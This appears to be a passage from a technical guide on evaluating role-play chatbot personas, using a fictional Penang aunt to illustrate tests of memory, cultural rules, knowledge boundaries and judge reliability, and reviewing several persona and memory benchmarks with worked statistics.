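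The tester should also check that Mei Ling doesn't apply her rule too widely. In a similar test, He and colleagues asked whether a green hat would suit a Saudi man, for whom it is acceptable. If the niece wants a dress fitting on 14 August, nothing in the profile gives her aunt a reason to object.

Answers in the side branches of Mei Ling's schedule don't enter the main conversation, so a slip at turn 10 can't influence what comes later. To measure survival as Zheng and colleagues do, the tester needs a few extra conversations in which the wedding comes up several times and every answer stays in the transcript. Each occasion has to require a new date, because otherwise the model could simply repeat its first choice:

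| Turn | What the niece says | Date that keeps the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "The hall has 14 August or 4 September. August is cheaper." | 4 September |
| 20 | "The hall has cancelled. They can do 28 August or 11 September." | 11 September |
| 40 | "Cousin Li wants your advice too. Her choices are 21 August and 18 September." | 18 September |

If Mei Ling chooses September at turns 5 and 20 but 21 August at turn 40, she has followed the anchor at two applicable turns and broken it at the third. If she instead says, "Her wedding. Let her mother choose," the result depends on whether the rule covers any wedding she advises on or only those she helps to arrange. The developer should specify this in the anchor before the first conversation.

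## Testing memory

A model playing Mei Ling has to meet four separate memory demands. It must stay consistent with the past given in her profile, and with the details it adds to that past during a long conversation. It must remember what her niece tells her, and it must not reveal any knowledge it has that Mei Ling would lack.

| Demand | Example at turn 40 | Good reply | What to check it against |
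|---|---|---|---|
| Her stated past | The niece asks what work she did | "Tailor." | The profile |
| A past she has invented | She said at turn 6 that she had kept a shop for thirty years. The niece asks how long she had it | "Thirty years." | Her own earlier replies |
| What the user has told her | The niece said at turn 8 that she no longer eats prawns. She asks what to order for dinner | "Chicken rice." | The user's messages |
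| What she should not know | A background note in the system prompt says that the niece resigned on Friday and has told nobody. The niece says, "Guess what I did on Friday" | "How should I know?" | A list of facts she has no access to |

These demands pull against each other. A model that answers everything freely will probably fail the last one, while a model that often pleads ignorance will pass it and fail the rest. A memory score therefore has to count both wrong answers and missing ones. (Customs such as the wedding rule also have to be remembered, but cultural anchors already test those.)

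### Fifty linked questions

PICON tests a persona's past by interrogating it. Kim and colleagues took the method from a 1954 CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. PICON automates the interrogators' three techniques: asking linked follow-up questions, confronting suspects with outside facts, and making them tell the same story again.

The test starts with ten questions about basics such as year of birth and number of children. GPT-5 then asks 40 more, each building on the persona's earlier answers. For example, a persona who claims to teach at Berkeley has to give a course code. Another model picks out names and claims that a web search can check, and the persona confirms whether the search result is what it meant. The test ends by repeating the ten opening questions. The first answers are still in the context window, so the persona could copy them.

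The linked questions matter because the profile doesn't contain all the answers. The model playing Mei Ling can take her age from the profile, but once it mentions a shop, it has to invent answers to questions about the shop's street, its rent and the year it closed. Later questions test whether the model can keep to those details.

The score for internal consistency combines two measures:

*C* = (number of replies that really answer the question) / *T*

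*N* = 1 − (number of replies that contradict an earlier one) / (*T* − *t*\*)

internal consistency = 2*CN* / (*C* + *N*)

*T* is the number of turns and *t*\* is the first turn with a real answer. *C* is cooperativeness, *N* is non-contradiction, and the last line is their harmonic mean, which is low if either measure is low.

Suppose Mei Ling answers the first of 50 questions and replies to the other 49 with "Long time ago. Who remembers?" She never contradicts herself, so *N* is 1, but she answers only one question, so *C* is 0.02. The tester has learned almost nothing about whether she can keep her story consistent. The harmonic mean penalizes this evasion, giving her 0.04 where an ordinary average would give her 0.51. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to avoid answering questions.

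Kim and colleagues tested ten personas from each of eight groups. These are the results for five of the groups and for the 63 people:

| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal consistency | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
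| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Consistent LLM to stay consistent. It contradicted itself slightly less often than the people did, but it answered only a fifth of the questions. Many of its other replies were unrelated to the interviewer's questions. Its training may have contributed to this, because a reply that ignores the question can still agree perfectly with the profile. But Kim and colleagues did not test the model without that training, so the size of any effect is unknown. The comparison with other groups is also uneven, because Nemotron Personas and Twin 2K 500 are sets of profiles that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, whereas Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter are fine-tuned models.

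The repeated questions should have been easy, and people lost a few points mainly because some replied that they had already answered. But some personas changed basic facts, such as a birth year that went from 1999 to 1944. When Kim and colleagues asked the same questions in a new conversation, Consistent LLM matched its earlier answers only 31% of the time and Character.ai 55%, so a long conversation is not the only cause of the inconsistency.

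This method needs some care with a curt persona, because an evasive answer such as "None of your business" may be just what Mei Ling would say to a stranger. Kim and colleagues told both the personas and the people to answer sincerely. Mei Ling's tester can have the niece ask the questions and keep to subjects an aunt would discuss.

The web checks are less useful for an invented character. Mei Ling is fictional, so it doesn't matter if no search can find her shop, but she would be wrong about a real place if she described a bridge from Penang to Singapore. Kim and colleagues leave fictional characters out. The checks did catch one persona giving the website of a tour company that doesn't seem to exist, and another naming a degree that a real business school doesn't offer. Even the people scored only 0.66 for agreement with outside facts, largely because 51% of their turns contained anything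 a search could check.

### A contradiction in three parts

One of the personas made these three statements:

1. It gave the full name of its spouse.
2. It said that the person with this name had died on 26 October 2004.
3. It gave the date on its marriage certificate as 27 June 2018.

Any two of the three replies can be true together, but not all three. The spouse may have died in 2004, the persona may have married that person in 2018, or it may have married someone else in 2018 after the death. The line-to-line score compares replies two at a time, so it would pass all three. The judge in PICON checks each reply against the whole conversation so far. Its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.83 against 0.89 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement).

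Mei Ling could make the same kind of mistake with a fact from her profile. Suppose she says that she opened her shop at twenty, and later says that she ran it for fifty years before retiring. Each statement is plausible by itself, but together they make her at least 70, and she is 68. A tester can catch this by listing every date, age and duration she gives and checking that they are consistent with each other and with her profile.

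Invented details are more likely to contradict each other when the questions stay on one subject. Kim and colleagues tested this with one persona from each group, spending the whole interview on work or education. Average internal consistency fell from 0.69 to between 0.59 and 0.64. Some personas became evasive. Those from Character.ai and the Human Simulacra group kept answering, but made up details and then contradicted them. Personas with broad, structured profiles were more consistent. The test covered only eight personas, so the evidence is tentative, but the result makes sense. Mei Ling's profile describes her trade in one word, so an hour of questions about tailoring would mostly test details the model had invented.

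### Recalling a fact and using it

Questioning a persona shows whether it can produce a fact when asked. Jia and colleagues, who found that models often ignore memories placed in front of them, built MemReal-Bench to compare this ability with using facts unprompted. The benchmark contains 511 direct questions and 310 situations, set in 4,617 turns of synthetic dialogue that they modelled on a month of real conversations with characters.

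In the test situations, the user's message does not mention the memory. To pass, the reply must contain a detail or choice that the message alone could not explain, but it doesn't have to recount the past. For example, if a user has asked for some distance when upset, a character who keeps that distance has used the memory.

| What the model writing the reply received | Direct questions correct | Situations passed |
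|---|---|---|
| No memories or recent dialogue | 0% | 8.7% |
| Memories found by A-Mem | 73.4% | 34.8% |
| Memories and guidance from MindMem | 82.6% | 59.0% |
| The relevant memories themselves | 96.7% | 50.7% |

The gap is clearest in the last row, where the model had the right memories in its input and could nearly always state the fact, but used it only about half the time. The direct questions concern only past events and rules of the fictional world, so the two columns aren't fully comparable. On the 176 situations that have matching questions, the gap is 41 points instead of 46.

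Even with the right memories, the model did worst in situations where the character had to adapt to the user's preferences, passing 7 of 35. It passed 21 of the 33 situations that depended on a rule of the fictional world. Jia and colleagues point out that using a preference requires working out which one applies at the moment. A rule such as "no magic after dark" applies whenever it is dark, but a user who likes both company and solitude may want either on a bad day.

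MindMem, Jia and colleagues' proposed system, recalled fewer facts than the model in the last row but used more of them. Before each reply, a small model reads notes about the user, the character and their relationship, predicts what the user needs, selects memories and suggests an aim for the reply. The model that writes the reply receives this guidance along with the memories, so it is less surprising that MindMem outperformed a model given only the correct memories.

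Even so, in 64 of the 100 failed MindMem replies that the researchers examined, the writing model had received the relevant memory but its reply didn't reflect it. In the other 36, the memory never reached the model.

The scores for situations are less certain than those for questions because it is harder to judge whether a reply reflects a memory than whether it names a date. The model judge's ratings matched those of a human panel on 80% of 60 situational replies and 93% of 30 direct answers. This uncertainty is too small to explain the 41-point gap, but it matters for the smaller categories.

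### Where the memory went missing

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMROLE*, divide such failures more finely. They collected scenes from 75 novels and used 64 of the books to train models to play the characters and to write out their reasoning before each reply. The model describes the situation, decides whether it needs a memory and which one, and plans what to say. To find its typical errors, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare 20,000 outputs from a partly trained model with reference versions. They sorted the errors into 12 types, and several of these show where a memory can get lost:

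| Stage | Error | What it would look like in Mei Ling |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | She doesn't consult her memory when she needs to | She plans her grandson's party as if he were any child |
| Finding | She misses the relevant memory or picks an irrelevant one | She remembers that he likes trains and suggests a train-shaped cake with peanut butter |
| Applying | She fails to combine several memories | She remembers his allergy and his favourite snack, but not that the snack contains peanuts |
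| Applying | Her reply doesn't follow her own plan | She plans to avoid peanuts and then recommends them |

Retrieving memories too often is also an error. The researchers found that 62.8% of the characters' turns needed no memory from earlier scenes. If Mei Ling brings up peanuts when her niece asks about trains, she has remembered the allergy, but at the wrong time. When a turn did need memories, it needed more than one about 65% of the time, so a test in which every situation depends on a single fact is easier than what the characters face in the novels.

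A model's written reasoning makes these errors easier to tell apart, but it doesn't reliably show what produced the reply. A model can write "avoid peanuts" in its reasoning while something else influences the reply. Many deployed chatbots also don't show their reasoning. A tester can avoid both problems by changing the request and seeing which changes fix the reply.

### Preferences that build up

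The allergy is a fact stated in one sentence, but users usually reveal what they want gradually. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with ten users and about 800 sessions on subjects such as films, restaurants and flights. In the first session on a subject, an ordinary request reveals a preference, which later sessions refine or change.

The researchers then set tasks at three points: before the user had revealed any relevant preference, right after the last relevant session, and after further sessions on other topics. The first test works like a no-persona baseline, since it measures how well the model does by guessing.

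Mei Ling's niece could reveal her preferences in the same way:

| Turn | What the niece says |
|---|---|
| 2 | "Where should we have the engagement lunch?" |
| 5 | "That restaurant was so loud I had a headache all night." |
| 12 | "Uncle is in a wheelchair until March." |
| 20 | "I'd pay more to sit in a garden." |
| 21 | "Where should we have the engagement lunch?" |
| 50 | "Where should we have the engagement lunch?" |

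The tester should ask about the lunch at turns 21 and 50, using a side branch each time. A good answer is somewhere quiet, with a garden and no steps.

PERMA scores these tasks in two ways. In one, the model picks the best of eight replies. In the other, it writes its own reply to a simulated user, who is satisfied only if the task is complete and the reply respects every preference. These are the results for MemOS, which did best of the memory systems on both measures for tasks about one subject:

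| Task | Picked the right reply | Satisfied the user with its first reply |
|---|---|---|
| One subject | 81.1% | 54.8% |
| Several subjects | 73.2% | 30.6% |

Picking a good reply is easier than writing one, as it was with local customs. But many first replies were close. On tasks about one subject, 80.1% satisfied the user after at most one correction. All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so the gap between the columns is more informative than the scores.

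Unrelated sessions hurt performance less than one might expect. Between the second test and the last, every memory system became less accurate at picking replies on tasks about one subject. But Liu and colleagues report that the success of first replies stayed generally stable, and some models that read the full history did not get worse on these tasks. Combining preferences from several subjects was harder than coping with unrelated sessions.

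Most of the memory systems did worse on tasks involving several subjects when they retrieved twenty memories instead of ten. The smaller model trained by Li and colleagues also did slightly worse with twenty. The extra memories may distract a model from the relevant ones.

### What the character should not know

In the first Sherlock Holmes novel, Holmes looks at a messenger in the street and correctly deduces his background. Inspector Lestrade isn't there. If a reader asks a chatbot playing Lestrade about that deduction, the chatbot should say he doesn't know, even though the model can describe it.

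Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying in Character*, wrote 4,386 questions of this kind about eight novels. Each has four possible answers and the option of declining. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them and should decline the other 1,944. The overall score is again a harmonic mean, this time weighted by the number of questions of each kind:

boundary score = (*n*ₖ + *n*ᵤ) / (*n*ₖ/*a*ₖ + *n*ᵤ/*a*ᵤ)

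Here *n*ₖ is the number of questions the character can answer and *a*ₖ the share it gets right. *n*ᵤ is the number it should decline and *a*ᵤ the share it declines. GPT-5-mini played the characters in every system:

| System | Known facts answered correctly | Unknown facts declined | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary search of the whole novel | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
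| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |

Searching the whole novel made the characters better informed but almost unable to say "I don't know". When Lestrade was questioned, the search returned passages about events that only Holmes and Watson had lived through. ReverieMem, Tang and colleagues' system, labels each fact with the characters who could know it because they took part in the event or saw it, belonged to an organisation where it was public, or shared it as common knowledge. A character can retrieve only the facts labelled with its name.

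The comparison gives ReverieMem an advantage, because the same kind of label determines which facts a character may retrieve and which questions it should decline. Even with this advantage, the characters failed to decline about 19% of the questions they should have declined. A filter on retrieval can't remove what a model learned in training, which may include the classics among the test novels, such as *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*. The labels were also checked by the researchers rather than by independent annotators.

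Declining every question doesn't work either. One stripped-down version of ReverieMem declined 93.1% of the questions about unknown facts but answered only 10.8% of the other questions correctly, for a boundary score of 17.8%.

Mei Ling's profile doesn't list what she doesn't know, so the developer has to write that list before anyone can test it. The niece's resignation belongs on the list if the system prompt mentions it. The tester should pair each question Mei Ling ought to decline, such as "Guess what I did on Friday", with a similar one she can answer, such as "What did I tell you about the restaurant?"

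A secret Mei Ling does know needs a different test. If the niece tells her about the resignation in confidence and the niece's mother then joins the chat, Mei Ling has to remember the news and keep it to herself. Li and colleagues count revealing such a secret and using knowledge the character could not have as separate types of error.

### The grandson's birthday

The satay probe in Mei Ling's schedule contains the word "peanut", which points the model straight to the allergy. A harder test leaves the word out. At turn 40, the tester opens two side branches. In one, the niece asks, "Is there anything the boy can't eat?" In the other, she writes:

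> "The boy turns seven on Saturday. Ten of his friends are coming. Which three snacks should I get from the night market?"

Night markets in Penang sell several snacks that usually contain peanuts without having "peanut" in their names. One is apam balik, a folded pancake with a filling of crushed peanuts and sugar. Suppose Mei Ling answers "Peanuts" in the first branch. Her replies in the second could be:

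| Snacks she suggests | What the reply shows |
|---|---|
| "Curry puffs. Jelly. Fruit. Tell the stall, no peanuts." | She used the memory |
| "Curry puffs. Jelly. Fruit." | She used the memory or was lucky |
| "Apam balik. Jelly. Fruit." | She didn't use the memory, or doesn't know what is in apam balik |
| "No peanuts for him. Get apam balik, jelly, fruit." | She found the memory but didn't apply it |

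To rule out luck, the tester runs the request ten times with the profile and ten times without it. If Mei Ling fails, the tester repeats the request in new branches with one sentence added. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Profile | Sentence added to the request | Lists without peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 of 10 |
| Mei Ling | None | 6 of 10 |
| Mei Ling | "Think about what you know about him first." | 9 of 10 |
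| Mei Ling | "He is allergic to peanuts." | 10 of 10 |

Here Mei Ling can state the allergy, but her lists are hardly safer than those of a model that was not given this information. Telling her to think about the boy nearly solves the problem, so she most likely wasn't trying to recall the allergy when she wrote the lists. If that sentence hadn't helped and only the last one had, she would probably have tried but failed to find the right memory.

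If apam balik stays on the list even after the niece mentions the allergy, the model is failing to apply the memory. The tester should then ask the model, without a persona, what goes into apam balik. If it leaves out the peanuts, the problem is the model's knowledge of food, and improving Mei Ling's memory won't fix it.

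## Deciding whether the four scores really differ

Suppose a tester finds that at turn 40 Mei Ling keeps her style in 61% of the replies that test it and her values in 77%. Her style may be fading faster than her values, but the gap could also arise because the values judge is more lenient than the style judge or because the values questions are easier. With few conversations, a gap of this size can also be due to chance. It is best to check the judges first, because a judge's errors affect every score it produces.

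### Agreement beyond chance

Imagine that a person and a model judge both read 100 of Mei Ling's replies and decide whether each one keeps security above excitement:

| | Judge says "kept" | Judge says "broken" |
|---|---|---|
| Person says "kept" | 84 | 6 |
| Person says "broken" | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 replies, which sounds good. But each of them says "kept" 90 times, so they would often agree even if they handed out those verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

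*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.88, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. The low figure reflects a real weakness, since the judge caught only four of the ten broken replies. A judge that labelled every reply "kept" would agree with the person on 90 replies, two more than this judge did, but its kappa would be 0.

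Kappa also depends on the share of replies that are broken. If half of the 100 were broken and the two raters still disagreed on 12, six in each direction, kappa would be 0.76. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks chatbot replies for listed violations, reports similar figures, with 88.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 between people, and 86.7% and 0.71 between people and the model judge. The kappas for style and values are comparable only if the two samples contain similar shares of broken replies.

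The human check by Abdulhai and colleagues shows how far the two measures can diverge. Thirty annotators rated pieces of dialogue from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted 4 or more as consistent. On contradictions between lines, the judge agreed with people 94.32% of the time in open conversation and 89.77% of the time for the simulated students. Yet kappa was only 0.470 in open conversation and 0.713 for the students. (They used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.)

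Their overall averages are harder to use, because the paper gives two sets:

| | People with each other | People with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, in the tables | 0.303 | 0.552 |
| Kappa, in the text | 0.063 | 0.400 |
| Raw agreement, in the tables | 72.91% | 80.03% |
| Raw agreement, in the text | 69.16% | 76.73% |

The text cites the tables for these results, so the figures should match. The tables are probably the better guide to agreement between people, because the four rows behind the 0.303 average to that number and none is below 0.213. But one row in the table for the judge gives 49.60% agreement and a kappa of 0.504. Kappa can't exceed the raw agreement it is calculated from, so the two columns can't describe the same comparisons.

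In both versions, the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This doesn't mean the judge is more accurate than a person. If the researchers compared it with the annotators' consensus, as some of their wording suggests, it may have matched the majority while individual annotators differed from it. The low agreement between people also suggests a problem with the question itself. If annotators can't agree on whether a depressed patient's reply fits his profile, there is no firm answer to check the judge against, and a change of a few points in the score is hard to interpret.

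People can agree much more closely on other material. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 model replies, and their ratings correlated at 0.967 on average. When annotators agree this closely, their disagreements can hardly explain why a judge's ratings differ from theirs. A judge can also be consistently wrong. If it mistakes Mei Ling's sarcasm about sleeping on the beach for encouragement, it will probably repeat the error if asked five times.

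### How well judges read characters

Agreement figures from general chatbot replies may not carry over to role-play, where the right reply is often less helpful or less polite than the wrong one. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a more basic skill than judging a performance. They gave models a two-line exchange from a novel, screenplay or video, named the first speaker, and asked who the second was. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people.

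These two figures come from different items, so the 22-point difference between them isn't a reliable measure of the gap. Zhou and colleagues kept only exchanges for which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer at most 50% confidence. The 20 volunteers then saw exchanges that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Both steps select exchanges that are hard for models, so the difference in ordinary dialogue is probably smaller. The models are also from mid-2025.

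One of the errors still matters for scoring style and values separately. Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't see how important something is, and the other speaker answers him. A later version of Gemini gave Hermione a 75% chance of being that speaker and Ron 10%, because the reply sounded too measured for Ron. It gave the tone more weight than the content of the exchange. A judge that does the same might give Mei Ling a good values score because she sounds like herself.

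Zhou and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over three or five of the judge's answers barely helped here either, but that a few worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy.

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a task that looks easier, choosing the better of two replies to the same conversation. Three annotators had already made each choice. On pairs that differed in role consistency, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 66.9% of the time, GPT-5 66.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65.5%, where guessing would give 50%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 71 pairs, which would make the gap between GPT-4o and Claude a single pair. But all three models disagreed with the annotators on about a third of the choices. None of them is a current model, but many published persona scores come from judges of that generation.

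Asking narrower questions seems to help models judge persona consistency. Li and colleagues, whose mismatched profiles showed the weakness of single overall marks, asked three open models separately about a reply's purpose, its attitude to the other person and its language. For each aspect, the model weighed whether the reply fitted the persona, went against it or gave too little evidence to tell. On the harder set of mismatches, strict accuracy rose from 36.5% to 68.2% for Qwen, from 20.0% to 54.9% for Mistral and from 3.9% to 60.3% for Llama.

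Part of that gain comes from finer scores. Scores on a five-point scale often tie, and the strict measure appears to count a tie as a failure, which would explain why Llama's 3.9% was far below chance. On a measure that penalizes ties less, Llama rose from 58.3 to 75.9, so the narrower questions probably improved its judgment too.

A judge also needs to be allowed to give no score. *TRACE Bench* (2026) uses the term "evaluation blindness" for what happens when a fixed rubric requires a score for something the dialogue contains no evidence about. If Mei Ling spends forty turns on train times and the rubric includes a score for how well she kept her values, the judge has to give one anyway. It will probably give much the same score at turn 10 and turn 40, which makes her values look stable when nobody has tested them.

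### How two judges can create a gap

Two figures describe a judge's errors more usefully than kappa does. One is *a*, the share of good replies that it passes, and the other is *b*, the share of broken replies that it passes. If Mei Ling really keeps a property in a share *q* of her replies, the judge will report

*m* = *aq* + *b*(1 − *q*)

Here is how that works for two invented judges:

| | Style judge | Values judge |
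|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed (*a*) | 95% | 95% |
| Broken replies passed (*b*) | 10% | 50% |
| Share Mei Ling really keeps (*q*) | 60% | 60% |
| Share the judge reports (*m*) | 61% | 77% |

These are the two scores from the start of the section, and there is no difference between the properties at all. The values judge lets half of the broken replies through. If the tester knows *a* and *b*, the true share follows by rearranging the formula:

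*q* = (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For values, (0.77 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) gives 0.60. A lenient judge also understates drift. If Mei Ling's true share fell from 90% to 60%, the score from this values judge would fall by only 13.5 points, because the judge's errors multiply every change by *a* − *b*, or 0.45.

To estimate *b*, people have to label a fair number of broken replies, but a persona that rarely breaks produces few of them. The tester can get more by giving the model a deliberately wrong profile, such as one that puts excitement first. These breaks will be blatant, and judges miss subtle ones more often, so the real *b* is probably somewhat higher than this estimate.

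### What a dissociation requires

A dissociation is a result in which one property changes while another does not, even though the test of the second could have detected a change. Showing that the second test was sensitive enough is the hard part. If Mei Ling's memory score falls from 90% to 60% while her values score stays at 95%, the 95% is not evidence that her values held steady if almost any chatbot would pass the values question.

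Both tests therefore have to be reliable, giving similar results when nothing has changed, and able to detect a loss. The simplest way to check the second requirement is to cause a loss on purpose and see whether the score falls. Two published contrasts meet this standard fairly well. In one, the rate at which assistants contradicted local customs barely changed when they gained a memory but fell after further training. In the other, ADHD self-reports stayed level while observers' ratings fell, but the self-reports had clearly separated high-trait from low-trait personas.

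Even with two good tests, one property's score may drop first only because its test is harder. The strongest evidence of a real difference is a pair of opposite results, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. For example, memory fails while values hold in one condition, and the reverse happens in another. A difference in test difficulty could explain either result alone, but it can't easily explain both.

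### Memory up 46 points, values unchanged

Cheng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *PsyMem*, report what looks like a very clear separation of memory from values. They trained two small open models to play characters from novels, using profiles with 26 numerical ratings, among them scores for Schwartz's ten values. In a second stage of training, the models also learned to base replies on memories retrieved from the novel. GPT-4o judged both properties:

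| Model | Version | Memory | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Without memory training | 44.20 | 81.90 |
| Llama | With memory training | 90.20 | 81.93 |
| Qwen | Without memory training | 53.00 | 81.33 |
| Qwen | With memory training | 91.80 | 81.74 |

Llama gained 46 points on memory and 0.03 on values. Most of the memory gain is a recovery, because the original Llama scored 83.20 on memory before it had any role-play training. The gain still shows that the memory score can change. The difference between the two gains is evidence that values are independent of memory only if the values score could have changed too.

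There are reasons to doubt that the values score separates models well. In the main comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the 16 models' values scores all lie between 79.05 and 81.93, while their memory scores range from 40.20 to 95.00. CharacterGLM-6B was by far the worst on memory and coherence, yet it scored 80.67 on values, slightly above GPT-4o's 80.11.

The formula helps to explain this. The judge rates each value from 1 to 5, and the score measures how close those ratings are to the character's reference ratings:

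score = 100 × [1 − (1/4) √((1/*n*) Σᵢ (*X*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ)²)]

*X*ᵢ is the judge's rating for value *i*, *R*ᵢ is the reference, *n* is the number of values, and 4 is the distance from one end of the scale to the other. To keep the sum short, take a character with five reference ratings of 4, 3, 2, 3 and 4, and suppose that the model's performance earns a 3 on everything:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 |
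|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rating | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The squared differences average 0.6, and the square root of that is 0.775. Dividing by 4 gives 0.194, so the score is 80.6. A performance that expressed no values would therefore fall in the middle of the published range. A character with the opposite priorities, rated 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, would still score 61.3.

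The reference ratings here are only an illustration. If the characters in the novels held more extreme values, answering 3 to every item would score lower, down to 50 for a character whose ratings were all 1s and 5s, and a score of 80 would be stronger evidence of fidelity. We therefore need to calculate what answering 3 throughout would score before treating a score near 80 as evidence of fidelity.

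The check against human raters has the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.96 between human and GPT-4o ratings of values. But the reference above has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with a row of 3s and 0.88 with the opposite character. Because ratings from 1 to 5 are all positive, the cosine stays high almost regardless of what the raters think.

The characters' values may well have stayed the same after memory training. One could check by rerunning the test with each character's values profile reversed. If the score then dropped toward 60, a change of 0.03 would be good evidence that the values were stable. If it stayed near 80, the test would be too insensitive to detect a loss.

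### Ratings that miss a lost memory

*Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, but it tests only one character, a gifted boy from a television series. The system stores beliefs about the boy and memories of earlier episodes, then writes his next line at chosen moments in the story. Language models rated each line from 0 to 5 on four general qualities, including fidelity to his personality and continuity with the dialogue.

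When the researchers removed the memories of earlier episodes, the average general rating fell by only 0.03 across the 21 moments that were supposed to need them. The score on a separate test of those memories fell from 0.88 to 0.28. The general ratings did drop in other comparisons, unlike the values score in PsyMem. The full system averaged 4.48, a version with only the boy's broad personality traits averaged 3.76, and a version with only the current dialogue averaged 2.77.

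So removing the boy's memories hardly changed the ratings, although removing his character did. One scene suggests why. A rival insults the boy's university, and the version without memories replies that she is only visiting to please her mother. The reply is rude, proud and in character, and it got nearly the same scores as the full system's reply. None of the four ratings required the boy to mention their earlier contests, so anyone relying on a general rating would have missed the loss of most of his past.

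The researchers sensibly made the judges pass an entry check with deliberately inserted errors. The judges' agreement was fairly high (an intraclass correlation of 0.81), but they were all copies of one model, so they may share blind spots. The result also shows a dissociation in only one direction. A double dissociation would also require the memory score to hold up when the system loses the boy's personality.

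The reverse question is whether two chatbots can remember equally well and still differ as characters. In *From Facts to Insights*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems that store only neutral facts with DualMem, which also stores what the facts mean to the persona. In one example, a woman has missed choir because of tuberculosis treatment, and her neighbours have been avoiding her. Asked why she stays at home, a chatbot with a facts-only memory suggests she is still recovering, while one with DualMem suggests she worries about how people see her.

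| | Mem0 (facts only) | DualMem |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts retrieved | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Relevant interpretations retrieved | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Character consistency, out of 5 | 4.18 | 4.37 |
| Average role-play quality, out of 5 | 4.00 | 4.16 |

Similar recall of facts went with a modest difference in role-play. But the two systems also differ in the models that write their memories, and DualMem's model had trained on this kind of task with the same judge, GPT-5.1, supplying the reward. Removing parts of DualMem gives a cleaner comparison:

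| Version of DualMem | Information richness | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.22 | 3.78 |
| Without interpretations | 4.12 | 3.57 |
| Without facts | 3.98 | 3.64 |

Losing the facts hurt information richness more, and losing the interpretations hurt logical quality more. This is the crossed pattern that a tester hopes for, although each loss lowered both scores and the differences are small. Some of the pattern also follows from how the scores are defined, since information richness is scored on whether the reply contains the key facts and logical quality on whether it contains the key interpretation.

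The judge's scores correlated with those of two annotators at 0.82 and 0.84, nearly as well as the annotators' scores correlated with each other (0.88). Zhang and colleagues also report over 99% agreement between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but this is less informative because their formula compares the two judges' average scores, not their verdicts on individual replies. The same formula gives 89% agreement between the scores for DualMem and for a chatbot with no memory system, the best and worst in the study.

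### Reading Mei Ling's four scores

For Mei Ling, the tester can use probes with clear passes and failures, and run each one in forty conversations. Ten would be too few. If she passed nine of the ten at turn 0 and six at turn 40, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time even if nothing had changed.

Each property also gets its own broken profile. One asks for long, enthusiastic replies, one puts excitement above security, one is happy with a wedding in the seventh lunar month, and one gives the grandson an allergy to prawns instead of peanuts. The table shows how many of forty conversations meet the original profile's requirement (the numbers are invented):

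| Property | What counts as a pass | Mei Ling, turn 0 | Mei Ling, turn 40 | No profile, turn 40 | Broken profile, turn 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Short sentences and a dry tone | 38 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Values | Most of the 20,000 ringgit goes into the bank | 37 | 36 | 33 | 32 |
| Cultural framing | The wedding is outside the seventh lunar month | 37 | 35 | 14 | 6 |
| Memory | The snack list contains no peanuts | 34 | 28 | 18 | 17 |

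The last column should be read first because it reveals a problem with the values test. Mei Ling still banks the money 32 times out of 40 with the broken values profile, which is supposed to make her prefer excitement. Her 36 at turn 40 is therefore not evidence that she kept her values. PsyMem's test may have the same problem. As before, the tester needs to make the surf school more tempting and run the test again. The other three tests can show a loss.

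Next comes the question of chance. For a change between two points with *n* conversations each, an approximate 95% interval is

(*p*₀ − *p*₄₀) ± 1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* + *p*₄₀(1 − *p*₄₀)/*n*)

where *p*₀ and *p*₄₀ are the shares of passes at turns 0 and 40. Style fell by 45 percentage points, with an interval from 28 to 62, so that loss is real. Memory fell by 15, but the interval runs from −3 to 33, and more conversations are needed. Cultural framing fell by 5, with an interval from −8 to 18. "The custom held" therefore means that any loss was probably smaller than 18 points.

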